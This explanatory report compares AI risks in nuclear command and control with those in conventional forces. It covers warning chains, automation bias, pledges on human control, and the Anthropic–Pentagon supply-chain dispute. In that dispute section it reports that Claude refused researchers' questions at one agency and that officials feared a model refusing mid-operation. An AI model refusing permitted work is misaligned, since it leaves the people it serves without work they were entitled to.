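# The risks of AI in nuclear command and control compared with AI in conventional military systems

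## What is being compared, and what does risk mean here?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state's leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit their orders. Conventional military systems are the weapons, sensors, planning tools and command networks that armed forces use in non-nuclear operations. States are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in both, quickly in conventional forces and slowly in nuclear ones. All nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are modernising their arsenals while investing in military AI, according to Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in June 2025.

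It is not obvious whether AI poses a greater risk in nuclear command and control or in conventional military systems. A failure in a nuclear system could kill far more people than a failure in a conventional one. But armed forces use AI far more often in conventional operations, so it has many more chances to fail there, and some of those failures could help start a nuclear war.

### What nuclear command and control does

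American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. Most writers conflate the two. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, insists on the distinction because AI could affect either the human process (NC2) or the equipment that carries information to it (NC3).

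The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, lists five functions:

- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance of nuclear forces.
- Planning is the writing and revision of plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information about friendly forces, possible targets and events abroad, including signs of an attack.
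- Decision-making is the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using the weapons.
- Force direction is the carrying out of the decision, which may be an order to fire, to stop or to disable weapons.

Nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) includes both maintenance schedules and missile warnings, but people have far longer to catch a mistake in a maintenance schedule. "AI in NC3" can refer to software similar to an office tool or to a system used close to the launch decision.

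The US nuclear command and control system has to meet what Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call the "always/never" requirement: crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These demands conflict, because almost anything that makes launching faster and more certain also removes an obstacle to an accidental or unauthorized launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that the system consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, under several services and commands, so it can't be inspected as a single machine.

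### One warning, from sensor to launch order

When a missile leaves a silo overseas, American infrared satellites detect the heat of its rocket within minutes. Ground-based radars in Alaska, Greenland, the United Kingdom and elsewhere then track it through the middle of its flight. Staff combine the sensor data with intelligence reports, check the automated displays by voice with the sensor sites, and pass the result to the commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command, who judges whether the warning is valid. The Department of Defense calls these steps surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Assessors look for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not produce a confident warning by itself.

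An emergency conference then connects the president with the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, puts the total warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles launched from submarines or from nearby. Detection, checking and discussion must all happen within that time.

The US president alone can authorise nuclear use. Military advisers may advise him, but they must then transmit and implement his order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces explains. The president proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him, and chooses among pre-planned strikes or options that planners have adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, turn his choice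 into a short encrypted code, the Emergency Action Message. They send it by several routes at once, including satellites and aircraft whose long trailing antennas can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed authenticators, and two people must act together. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the right code. Commanders can still recall a bomber after it has been sent, but nobody can stop a land-based missile after launch.

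How much a warning matters depends on when a state intends to fire. A launch-on-warning posture lets a state fire its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. It could instead wait for the first detonations, or absorb the whole attack before responding. SIPRI counts Russia and the United States among the states with a launch-on-warning posture, while Hays writes that the United States deliberately leaves its intentions unclear. Both can be true, because forces that can fire within minutes give a president the option to launch on warning without requiring it. A false alarm, from AI or any other source, can lead most directly to a mistaken launch under this posture. Shanahan points out that in other crises leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, and AI would then affect their choice mainly through intelligence and planning.

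Other nuclear states also organise command differently from the United States. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), China has a simpler system with little Cold War hardware to replace, while India and Pakistan concentrate command close to their political centres, which raises worries about single points of failure. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, and China may require a collective decision before using them. The same faulty software could therefore be much more dangerous in one country than in another.

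### What AI does in conventional forces

Intelligence analysis is the broadest conventional military use of AI. Software searches images, databases and open sources for things an analyst would want to see. Project Maven, a US Defense Department effort that began in 2017, applied computer vision to this task. Target identification is a narrower task, such as deciding whether the vehicle in a picture is a missile launcher or a lorry, but its errors are more dangerous.

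A decision-support system describes a situation, predicts what will happen next or recommends an action, but a person makes the decision. The three tasks differ in difficulty. SIPRI notes that software may predict a ballistic missile's impact point very well, because physics governs its path, yet fail to infer what an enemy commander intends. Even a display that only describes the situation can push a commander towards a conclusion through its layout and wording.

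An autonomous weapon goes further because, once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without more human input. Air and missile defence lies on the border between the two, because an incoming object may leave the operator only enough time to approve the machine's proposed action or let it go ahead.

Human operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, use the case to show that a human "in the loop" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. They also describe the opposite problem, a trust gap, in which people reject a machine that performs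 better than they do. Both are failures to judge the machine properly, and training people against one can encourage the other.

### Rules, learning and language

The word AI covers several kinds of software. One kind, rule-based automation, follows if-then rules that people have written. Horowitz and colleagues call it "first wave" AI and note that nuclear organisations have relied on it for decades in early warning, targeting and launch control. It works well in situations its designers can foresee, but often badly in others.

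In machine learning, engineers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs fit them. No one writes the resulting rules down, so even the builders often cannot explain a particular output. An enemy can also attack the system in new ways, by tampering with the training data or by giving the finished system inputs that make it misidentify something with high confidence.

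A language model is a machine-learning system, trained on text, that can summarise, advise and plan. SIPRI warns that staff may overestimate it because they can question it in ordinary sentences. In September 2025 Shanahan judged such models too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. His criticism of their brittleness applies to the models of that time, but opacity is more closely tied to machine learning itself.

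A claim that a state "uses AI" in its nuclear forces might refer to an if-then program from the Cold War or to a language model that drafts options for a general. Evidence about the safety of the first is very little help in judging the safety of the second.

### Why "nuclear versus conventional" misleads

Horowitz and colleagues sorted the effects of automation on nuclear stability into three categories according to where the software is used, and SIPRI kept essentially the same division in 2025. AI in NC3 includes software for warning, targeting and decisions on nuclear use. AI in nuclear delivery vehicles covers software in the craft that carry the warheads, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously. Conventional AI with nuclear consequences covers software in non-nuclear systems that can change what a nuclear-armed opponent believes,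 fears or is able to do.

One reason for such effects is entanglement, which means that nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors, missiles or communications. This sharing is common. Russia's Iskander system launches missiles with either kind of warhead, and some American missile-warning radars also serve missile defence. Saltini and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by US government auditors that most NC3 systems support both nuclear and conventional missions. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a shared satellite could read it as an attack on its nuclear forces, even if the attacker was targeting only an army's communications.

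The other reason is that conventional uses of AI may threaten nuclear forces. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Counterforce means attacks on an opponent's military forces, including its nuclear weapons and their command systems. Software that helps drones find mobile missile launchers would ordinarily be called conventional, yet it improves counterforce and may make the other side doubt its second-strike capability. How much AI can achieve in this role is disputed, but the possibility is enough to matter for classification.

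The useful comparison is between AI inside nuclear systems (both NC3 and delivery vehicles), the direct harm that AI does in conventional forces, and AI in conventional forces that pushes a conflict towards nuclear use. A simple split between nuclear and conventional AI would cover the people that launcher-finding software might wrongly kill on the battlefield, but leave out the nuclear war it might help to cause. Horowitz and colleagues, who were asking about nuclear stability, don't include direct conventional harm. It needs to be added because failures of automated conventional weapons are already killing people, as the Patriot shootings showed. Some systems fit more than one category, such as a radar with an AI upgrade that serves both missile defence and nuclear warning. Shanahan adds that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI in a neighbouring conventional system has shaped the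 information they see.

### How a conflict reaches nuclear use

Nuclear escalation is the growth of a conventional conflict past some critical threshold until one side uses nuclear weapons. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, for instance because it expects to lose its missiles unless it fires them. It is inadvertent when a deliberate act unexpectedly crosses an opponent's threshold. For example, a pilot might follow orders to destroy a radar that the enemy depends on for warning of a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when it results from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act.

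The categories matter because they need different remedies. Better testing may prevent a malfunction, but it doesn't help when a weapon works perfectly and hits something the other side regards as untouchable. A launch ordered because of a false alarm is an important case that is harder to classify, because the leader acts on purpose but the cause is an error. It fits better under accidental escalation, since a safer system would have prevented the error.

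### What "greater risk" means

Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. For a tool in regular use a third quantity is needed, exposure, meaning how widely and how often forces use it. The expected harm in a year is then

N × p × s

where N is the number of uses in the year, p is the probability that a single use leads to the harm, and s is the severity, for example in deaths. For a warning system that never switches off, hours of operation can take the place of uses.

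Exposure, meaning how often a system is used, can reverse a conclusion about its risk. If a new targeting tool halves the error rate per strike but makes strikes so easy that a force carries out three times as many, expected wrongful deaths rise by half. Exposure also matters for the launcher-finding software, because it is used as widely as a conventional tool and its errors could contribute to a nuclear war.

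Marginal risk is the change that AI causes, compared with the same system without it:

marginal risk = risk with AI − risk without AI

The change in risk from adding AI can be negative. Hays suggests that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and give leaders more time to confer, reducing the chance of a mistaken launch. Nuclear war is also about as severe whether or not AI has a part in it, so its severity alone cannot establish that AI in NC3 is the greater danger. That depends on how much AI changes the probability of nuclear war. Shanahan concedes that some of AI's incremental effects might differ little from those of older technology, but still urges precaution because compounding failures could be catastrophic.

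The following figures are invented to show how two risks with the same expected death toll can differ. If forces use a conventional tool 20,000 times a year and it causes one extra wrongful death per thousand uses, its marginal risk is 20 deaths a year. If a change to a warning system raises the yearly chance of a nuclear war by one in a million, and such a war would kill 20 million people, the change also adds an expected 20 deaths a year. Investigators could check the conventional figure against records, but no record could confirm the one-in-a-million estimate or distinguish it from one in ten thousand, which would make the expected toll a hundred times larger. The conventional tool would also cause deaths steadily, while the change to the warning system would almost certainly cause none but would carry a remote chance of catastrophe.

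Measuring the risk that AI adds also requires a realistic baseline. For missile warning, the system "without AI" usually means rule-based automation with human checks, which has its own faults. For target identification, it may be a tired analyst looking through images. SIPRI asks whether AI introduces new risks, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of nuclear escalation. Answering that requires a comparison with the mistakes these people and programs already make.

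## Where do militaries use AI now, and what rules limit it?

In conventional military work, American forces rely on AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office tasks, and they used it in their recent operations in Iran. In nuclear command, the US government has committed itself only to supporting uses, and outsiders can't tell how many of these are in use. Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, a decision that hardly any official has proposed automating. They have promised much less about the software that informs such a decision, and even less about AI in conventional war.

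### What US Strategic Command wants from AI

US Strategic Command, which leads the modernisation of NC3, has grown more confident about AI in its public statements. In October 2024 its commander at the time, Gen. Anthony Cotton, described advanced AI and data analysis as a source of "decision advantage" and stronger deterrence. He also saw a chance to better integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball. In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that the command would use machine learning to help people decide faster. Hays quotes him asking for data scientists who could work at several classification levels, and describing an opportunity to bring machine learning into the architecture of nuclear systems. A year later his successor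 called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission because they help staff interpret vast streams of data.

"Integral to the mission" is vague because Strategic Command's mission includes intelligence, planning and electronic warfare as well as the launch chain. A program that interprets data streams might sort intelligence reports, look for faults in a radio network or help judge whether a satellite has detected a missile. The commander also had a reason to stress how much his command was doing, because he was speaking during a department-wide drive for an "AI-first" workforce. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that in August 2026 the head of the command, Adm. Correll, again urged the Pentagon to use AI for "decision and warfighting advantage", a phrase that also does not specify where the software would be used.

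Hays, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in January 2026, found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. He attributed this to prudence and lasting ambivalence. The AI work he describes is outside those nodes. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software that would defend military networks against cyberattack on its own. Engineers are also exploring whether AI could help distinguish a real launch from space debris or reflected sunlight.

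Scharre and Depp (2026) came to a similar judgement in June, when the defence website War on the Rocks asked them to revisit their article from two years earlier on AI and nuclear stability. They said that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and business functions. Work on nuclear systems had not stopped, and they gave the cybersecurity of NC3 as an example. Their view is compatible with Strategic Command's account of itself, because one command can use a good deal of AI for analysis while the department as a whole spends its effort elsewhere.

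Hays also sorts possible uses of AI in NC3 into three illustrative levels of risk. He rates maintenance forecasts, equipment diagnostics and training simulators as low. He rates software that prioritises information for commanders or reroutes their messages as medium, because it could bias what leaders see or cut one of them out of a discussion. High-risk uses include launch-on-warning decisions that depend on opaque models, and strikes that no senior person has reviewed. These ratings are his judgement, since there is no record of AI incidents in NC3 to base them on. The official language is too vague to show which level applies, since "interpreting data streams" could describe a use at any of the three.

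### Why modernisation may bring more AI into NC3

Many NC3 components began as analogue equipment, and the Pentagon is only now replacing them with digital systems. Machine learning needs digital data, so each replacement makes machine learning easier to add. The Pentagon is also building conventional networks whose tools would suit nuclear work. Its Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme aims to connect sensors, weapons and command posts on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and to use AI to combine their data. The Air Force's part of the programme, the Advanced Battle Management System, has no formal role in nuclear operations, but Hays thinks its pattern recognition could help NC3 later. If that happens, nuclear staff may end up using software that engineers designed and tested for conventional battles, where commanders often prize speed and can recover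 from some mistakes.

Hays found no dedicated body with the legal power to certify AI for use in NC3. He considers existing oversight badly inadequate because its designers did not plan for software that can change its behaviour over time and needs repeated checks after approval. He proposes a national certification authority that would set standards, oversee independent tests and require a new certificate whenever a model or its surroundings change materially. Strategic Command formally leads NC3, but responsibility for it remains divided among several organisations. American exposure is therefore low mainly because officials have not yet taken the decision that would raise it, and no specialised regulator would slow them down if they did.

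### The other nuclear states

Much less is publicly known about other countries. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Gebara (2026) listed Poseidon, an underwater drone, among Russia's novel nuclear weapons, but Poseidon is a delivery vehicle and not part of the command system. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Cold War system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter is old automation and isn't evidence of machine learning. Neither example shows what software Russian officers use today to assess a warning or plan a strike.

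China has publicly agreed that people must control the use of nuclear weapons, but it has disclosed far less about what AI does in its warning and planning systems. Hays advises the United States to assume, for planning purposes, that both China and Russia will put increasingly sophisticated AI into their NC3, but he does not report that either has done so. Britain and France have also made pledges about human control, but these do not describe their software. No public account of India's or Pakistan's nuclear forces is detailed enough to estimate how often they use AI, or for what.

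Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed description of warning software would help an enemy deceive it. Governments also have reasons to mislead. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want opponents to believe that its retaliation is automatic. Another might stress human control to look responsible. The claim that nuclear exposure to AI is low is therefore reasonably well supported for the United States, but closer to a guess for the other eight nuclear-armed states.

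### How widely conventional forces use AI

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. Its leading projects include drone swarms, AI agents for managing battles, and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives a workforce of about three million people access to commercial language models. Most of those people will never choose a target, so the figure measures access to AI rather than how many dangerous decisions involve it. It also shows how fast a general-purpose tool can spread once the department approves it.

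Contracts also indicate the scale of military AI use. In July 2025 four American companies signed agreements worth up to $200 million each to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of advanced AI, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems. Defence and security agencies had reportedly already used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

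Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon's most notable use of AI in Iran was to support intelligence analysis and planning, which would make it decision-support software. The Pentagon has not published how many targeting decisions the software influenced. An air campaign can require a great many such decisions, so even a small error rate could matter.

Data usually passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon that can reach the target. In 2021, a US commission on AI and national security expected AI to automate some of these steps, so that forces could find and hit targets faster. Kimball, who cites the commission, worries that this speed will weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. A person may still give the final approval, but fewer people will have examined the target before then.

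American plans now go beyond decision support. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The announcement does not show how many autonomous weapons the United States has in service.

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly uncrewed weapons can become common. Correll attributed more than 70 per cent of over a million Russian casualties to drones. His figure does not separate drones that used AI from those that did not, and human pilots steer many drones throughout the attack. But both Ukraine and Russia have fitted some drones with software that can stay locked on a target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. An army that already flies this many drones can add autonomy to them by changing a component or the software.

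Israel has used AI in choosing targets. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that a program called Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputed the account and described its systems as tools that help analysts. China's armed forces have made "intelligentised" warfare, meaning warfare built around AI, an official aim. Since China has not fought a major war for decades, its exercises and weapons displays are better evidence of its ambitions than of how the systems perform.

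These figures count different things (users, contracts, casualties and names on a list), so they can't be added together, but they leave little doubt that AI has many more opportunities to fail in conventional forces. AI now has almost no opportunity to fail in nuclear warning, but a single procurement decision could quickly change that. A machine-learning component in a missile-warning system would run all 8,760 hours of the year, even if no one fired a missile or declared a crisis.

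### What the nuclear pledges cover

Governments have made several commitments about AI and nuclear weapons since 2022:

- In July 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They made the promise in a paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
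- In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In December 2024 Congress passed a defence act whose section 1638 states American policy on the subject. Under that policy AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards".
- In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Its resolutions do not bind member states.

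Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise made by the three Western powers also covers actions critical to "informing" that decision. Cotton repeated the American version in 2025, when he said that a person would stay "in the loop" for all such actions. Read strictly, this wording should apply to the officers who judge whether a missile warning is valid.

Even the broader formula allows AI in missile warning. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports an attack with high confidence. An officer has two minutes to accept or reject the report and accepts it, and the president then decides to fire. The United States could say it had kept its promise because a person took part at each critical step, even though the officer might have had no practical way to check the report. Hays warns that oversight often collapses under time pressure, and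 would require designers to give people the time and information to question the output.

The American statute is also limited in scope. Congress named three safeguards that AI should not weaken: the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a presidential decision. These mostly concern what happens after the president has decided. The list omits advice to the president and the analysis behind a warning. The provision is a statement of policy and does not prohibit any particular system.

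No binding international agreement covers AI in nuclear decisions, but China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have all endorsed some form of human control. Russia, the fifth, had made no matching public pledge when Biden and Xi issued theirs in 2024. Hays's statement in January 2026 that there were no binding agreements "or even shared norms" is therefore too sweeping about norms. Scharre and Depp describe the agreement between Biden and Xi as modest progress and a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

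It would be hard to check whether a state kept such a promise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, as Gebara noted. While it worked, inspectors could visit bases and count warheads. An inspector at a command centre could not easily tell whether an officer was free to overrule the software or was merely expected to approve its conclusions, and a software update could quickly change the arrangement. Self-interest gives states a reason to keep the promise, since few leaders want to lose control of their own nuclear weapons. They have less reason to limit AI in warning and analysis, where it might help them understand an attack in time.

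### Rules for conventional weapons

The main American rule on autonomy in conventional weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Senior officials must review certain kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise the necessary judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, then leaving the weapon to find a target that fits those limits.

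The directive governs weapons, so it does not regulate a program that lists people for someone else to attack, though such a program could affect far more lives than a single autonomous drone. The laws of war still apply, including the duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions in attack. The attacker has the same obligations whether a target came from software or from an analyst, but these laws do not set a maximum error rate for the software or a minimum time for checking its output.

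In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on military AI that would go further, one called the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. Frudd says they are meant to preserve human accountability and judgement, and to protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads. Congress had passed neither by late November.

International rules are no firmer. Governments have discussed military AI at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023 and cover decision support as well as weapons. About 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the Seoul summit in 2024, but China did not, and the document is not legally binding. Separate UN talks in Geneva, held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deal only with lethal autonomous weapons. These talks could in principle produce binding rules, but they work by consensus,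 so any state can block an agreement.

A pledge on nuclear weapons can be short because everyone knows which event it must prevent. Rules for conventional systems have to cover a missile-defence gun, a drone and an intelligence database, which need different amounts of human supervision. If a person had to approve each target, a missile could sink a ship whose gun has only seconds to stop it. Flexible rules are therefore reasonable, but a phrase such as "appropriate levels" leaves most of the decision about supervision to the armed force that wants to use the weapon.

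### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

For a time, a commercial contract seemed likely to restrict AI weapons more tightly than the Pentagon's directive did. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, on classified US government networks. The Pentagon later wanted Anthropic's model Claude available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

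Anthropic objected to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but its objection to autonomous weapons was more practical. In February 2026 the company said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It left open the possibility that better models would one day be suitable. The disagreement mattered because American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" would include some uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out.

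On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts. He issued the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both in court.

The courts reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under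 FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) explains that the rulings depend on different statutes. The California judge read one statute as requiring a bad motive. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had shown no such motive but held that the other statute did not require one.

The appeals judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the government that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had also abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority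 considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were both arguing about reliability. Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack when it should not, while the Pentagon feared that a tool would stop working when soldiers needed it. A military that depends on language models may face both dangers. The Pentagon also has a fair point about authority, since voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no say over a supplier's terms of service. But it wanted to remove Anthropic's limit without offering an equally specific one of its own.

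Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider on 15 October (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Five days later, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties urged the court to grant the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards, and warned that other developers would hesitate to set safeguards if any restriction the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. The challenge was still open in mid-November. Even if Anthropic wins, its conditions can't serve as a general rule for military AI, because the Pentagon has other suppliers on its classified networks.

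### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have also begun to discuss military AI beyond nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of the technology. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

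Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes several versions of the agreement from that interview. In one, people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In others, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement.

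These versions would differ greatly in practice. A rule about any military decision could apply to a single drone selecting a vehicle, but a general who orders an offensive would satisfy a rule about starting major operations even if every drone then selected its own targets. A nuclear strike would count as a major action under any sensible definition, so the understanding adds little on nuclear use beyond what Biden and Xi had already said. Software that only gives advice would probably fall outside all the versions, since a person still makes the decision.

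The Chinese government's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the government's news agency, that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The quoted words do not mention military operations. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the trip, but he had told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That position need not rule out a bilateral understanding with China, but it makes a wider treaty with American support less likely.

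By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They also had not settled which operations were "major" or how much human participation was enough. The incident channel may be more useful than the pledge if it covers military systems. If a software fault sent an autonomous vessel towards the other side's ships, a prompt explanation might stop commanders from treating the approach as an attack. They would have to believe the explanation, though, and a state planning a real attack would have a strong incentive to send the same message.

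## How could AI in missile warning lead to a mistaken nuclear launch?

As long as people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, a mistake in warning software can cause a launch only if nobody catches it in time. The mistake has to get past the other sensors, the officers who assess the warning, and a leader who may have only minutes to decide. AI could make such mistakes rarer, but it could also weaken these checks. A single model that interprets data from all the sensors can make the same mistake with each of them, and officers may be unable to check its output in time.

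### From a flash of heat to a decision

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated a series of false alarms for the Senate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they explained that the American system at the time compared each hot spot detected by infrared satellite with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, so engineers must choose how sensitive to make the detector. If they set it to miss almost no launches, it will also report many harmless events. In 1979 the American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about such events or about changes to the sensors, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America.

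Machine learning would most naturally be used in the next step, when software decides what the hot spot is. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reports that Northrop Grumman was developing such a program for the US Space Force in 2024. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Such software could raise a false alarm, or false positive, by labeling something harmless as a missile. It could also label a missile as harmless, which is a false negative, and the attack might then go unnoticed until another sensor detected it.

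The system then combines, or fuses, data from the different sensors. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) cites a report that the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) was already helping to create Pathfinder, an AI system that would merge military, commercial and government sensor data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced more such work in September 2026. Fusion can expose an error, for example when radar shows nothing where a satellite has reported a missile, but it can also spread an error from one sensor's reading to another's. A model that has learned that radar tracks usually follow satellite reports may classify a faint radar echo as a missile because a satellite reported one. The officer then sees two sensors in agreement, although the satellite report influenced how the model interpreted the radar.

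Hruby and Miller doubt that officers assessing a warning could easily notice an error in an AI system's output, or work out their own answer, in the time available. Some commanders have nevertheless wanted machines to do more of this work. In February 2020 Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that people should supervise missile detection instead of approving each result, so that the military could use the machines' speed.

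Hruby and Miller estimate that a leader facing an intercontinental attack has about 15 minutes to decide. The leader works from a summary, which may omit doubts raised by people further down the chain. In Russia, an automated warning goes to the leadership, while the duty officer reports on a separate channel, where he can argue that the warning is an error. A Russian leader could therefore receive the warning before hearing the officer's objection.

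The yearly risk of a mistaken launch from this cause is roughly

false alarms per year × chance that the other sensors fail to expose one × chance that officers accept it × chance that the leader then fires

AI could change each of these factors, raising some and lowering others. Suppose a new system produces a tenth as many false alarms, but officers trust it so much that they are 20 times as likely to accept each one. The risk would double, even though the engineers could truthfully report a 90 per cent cut in false alarms.

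### Why most alarms would be false

If attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate sensor will produce mostly false alarms. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that a sensor makes one check a day and that the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

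P(attack | alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the daily chance of an attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is about 1 per cent, but a warning officer who knew that the sensor was "99 per cent accurate" might assume the chance was 99 per cent.

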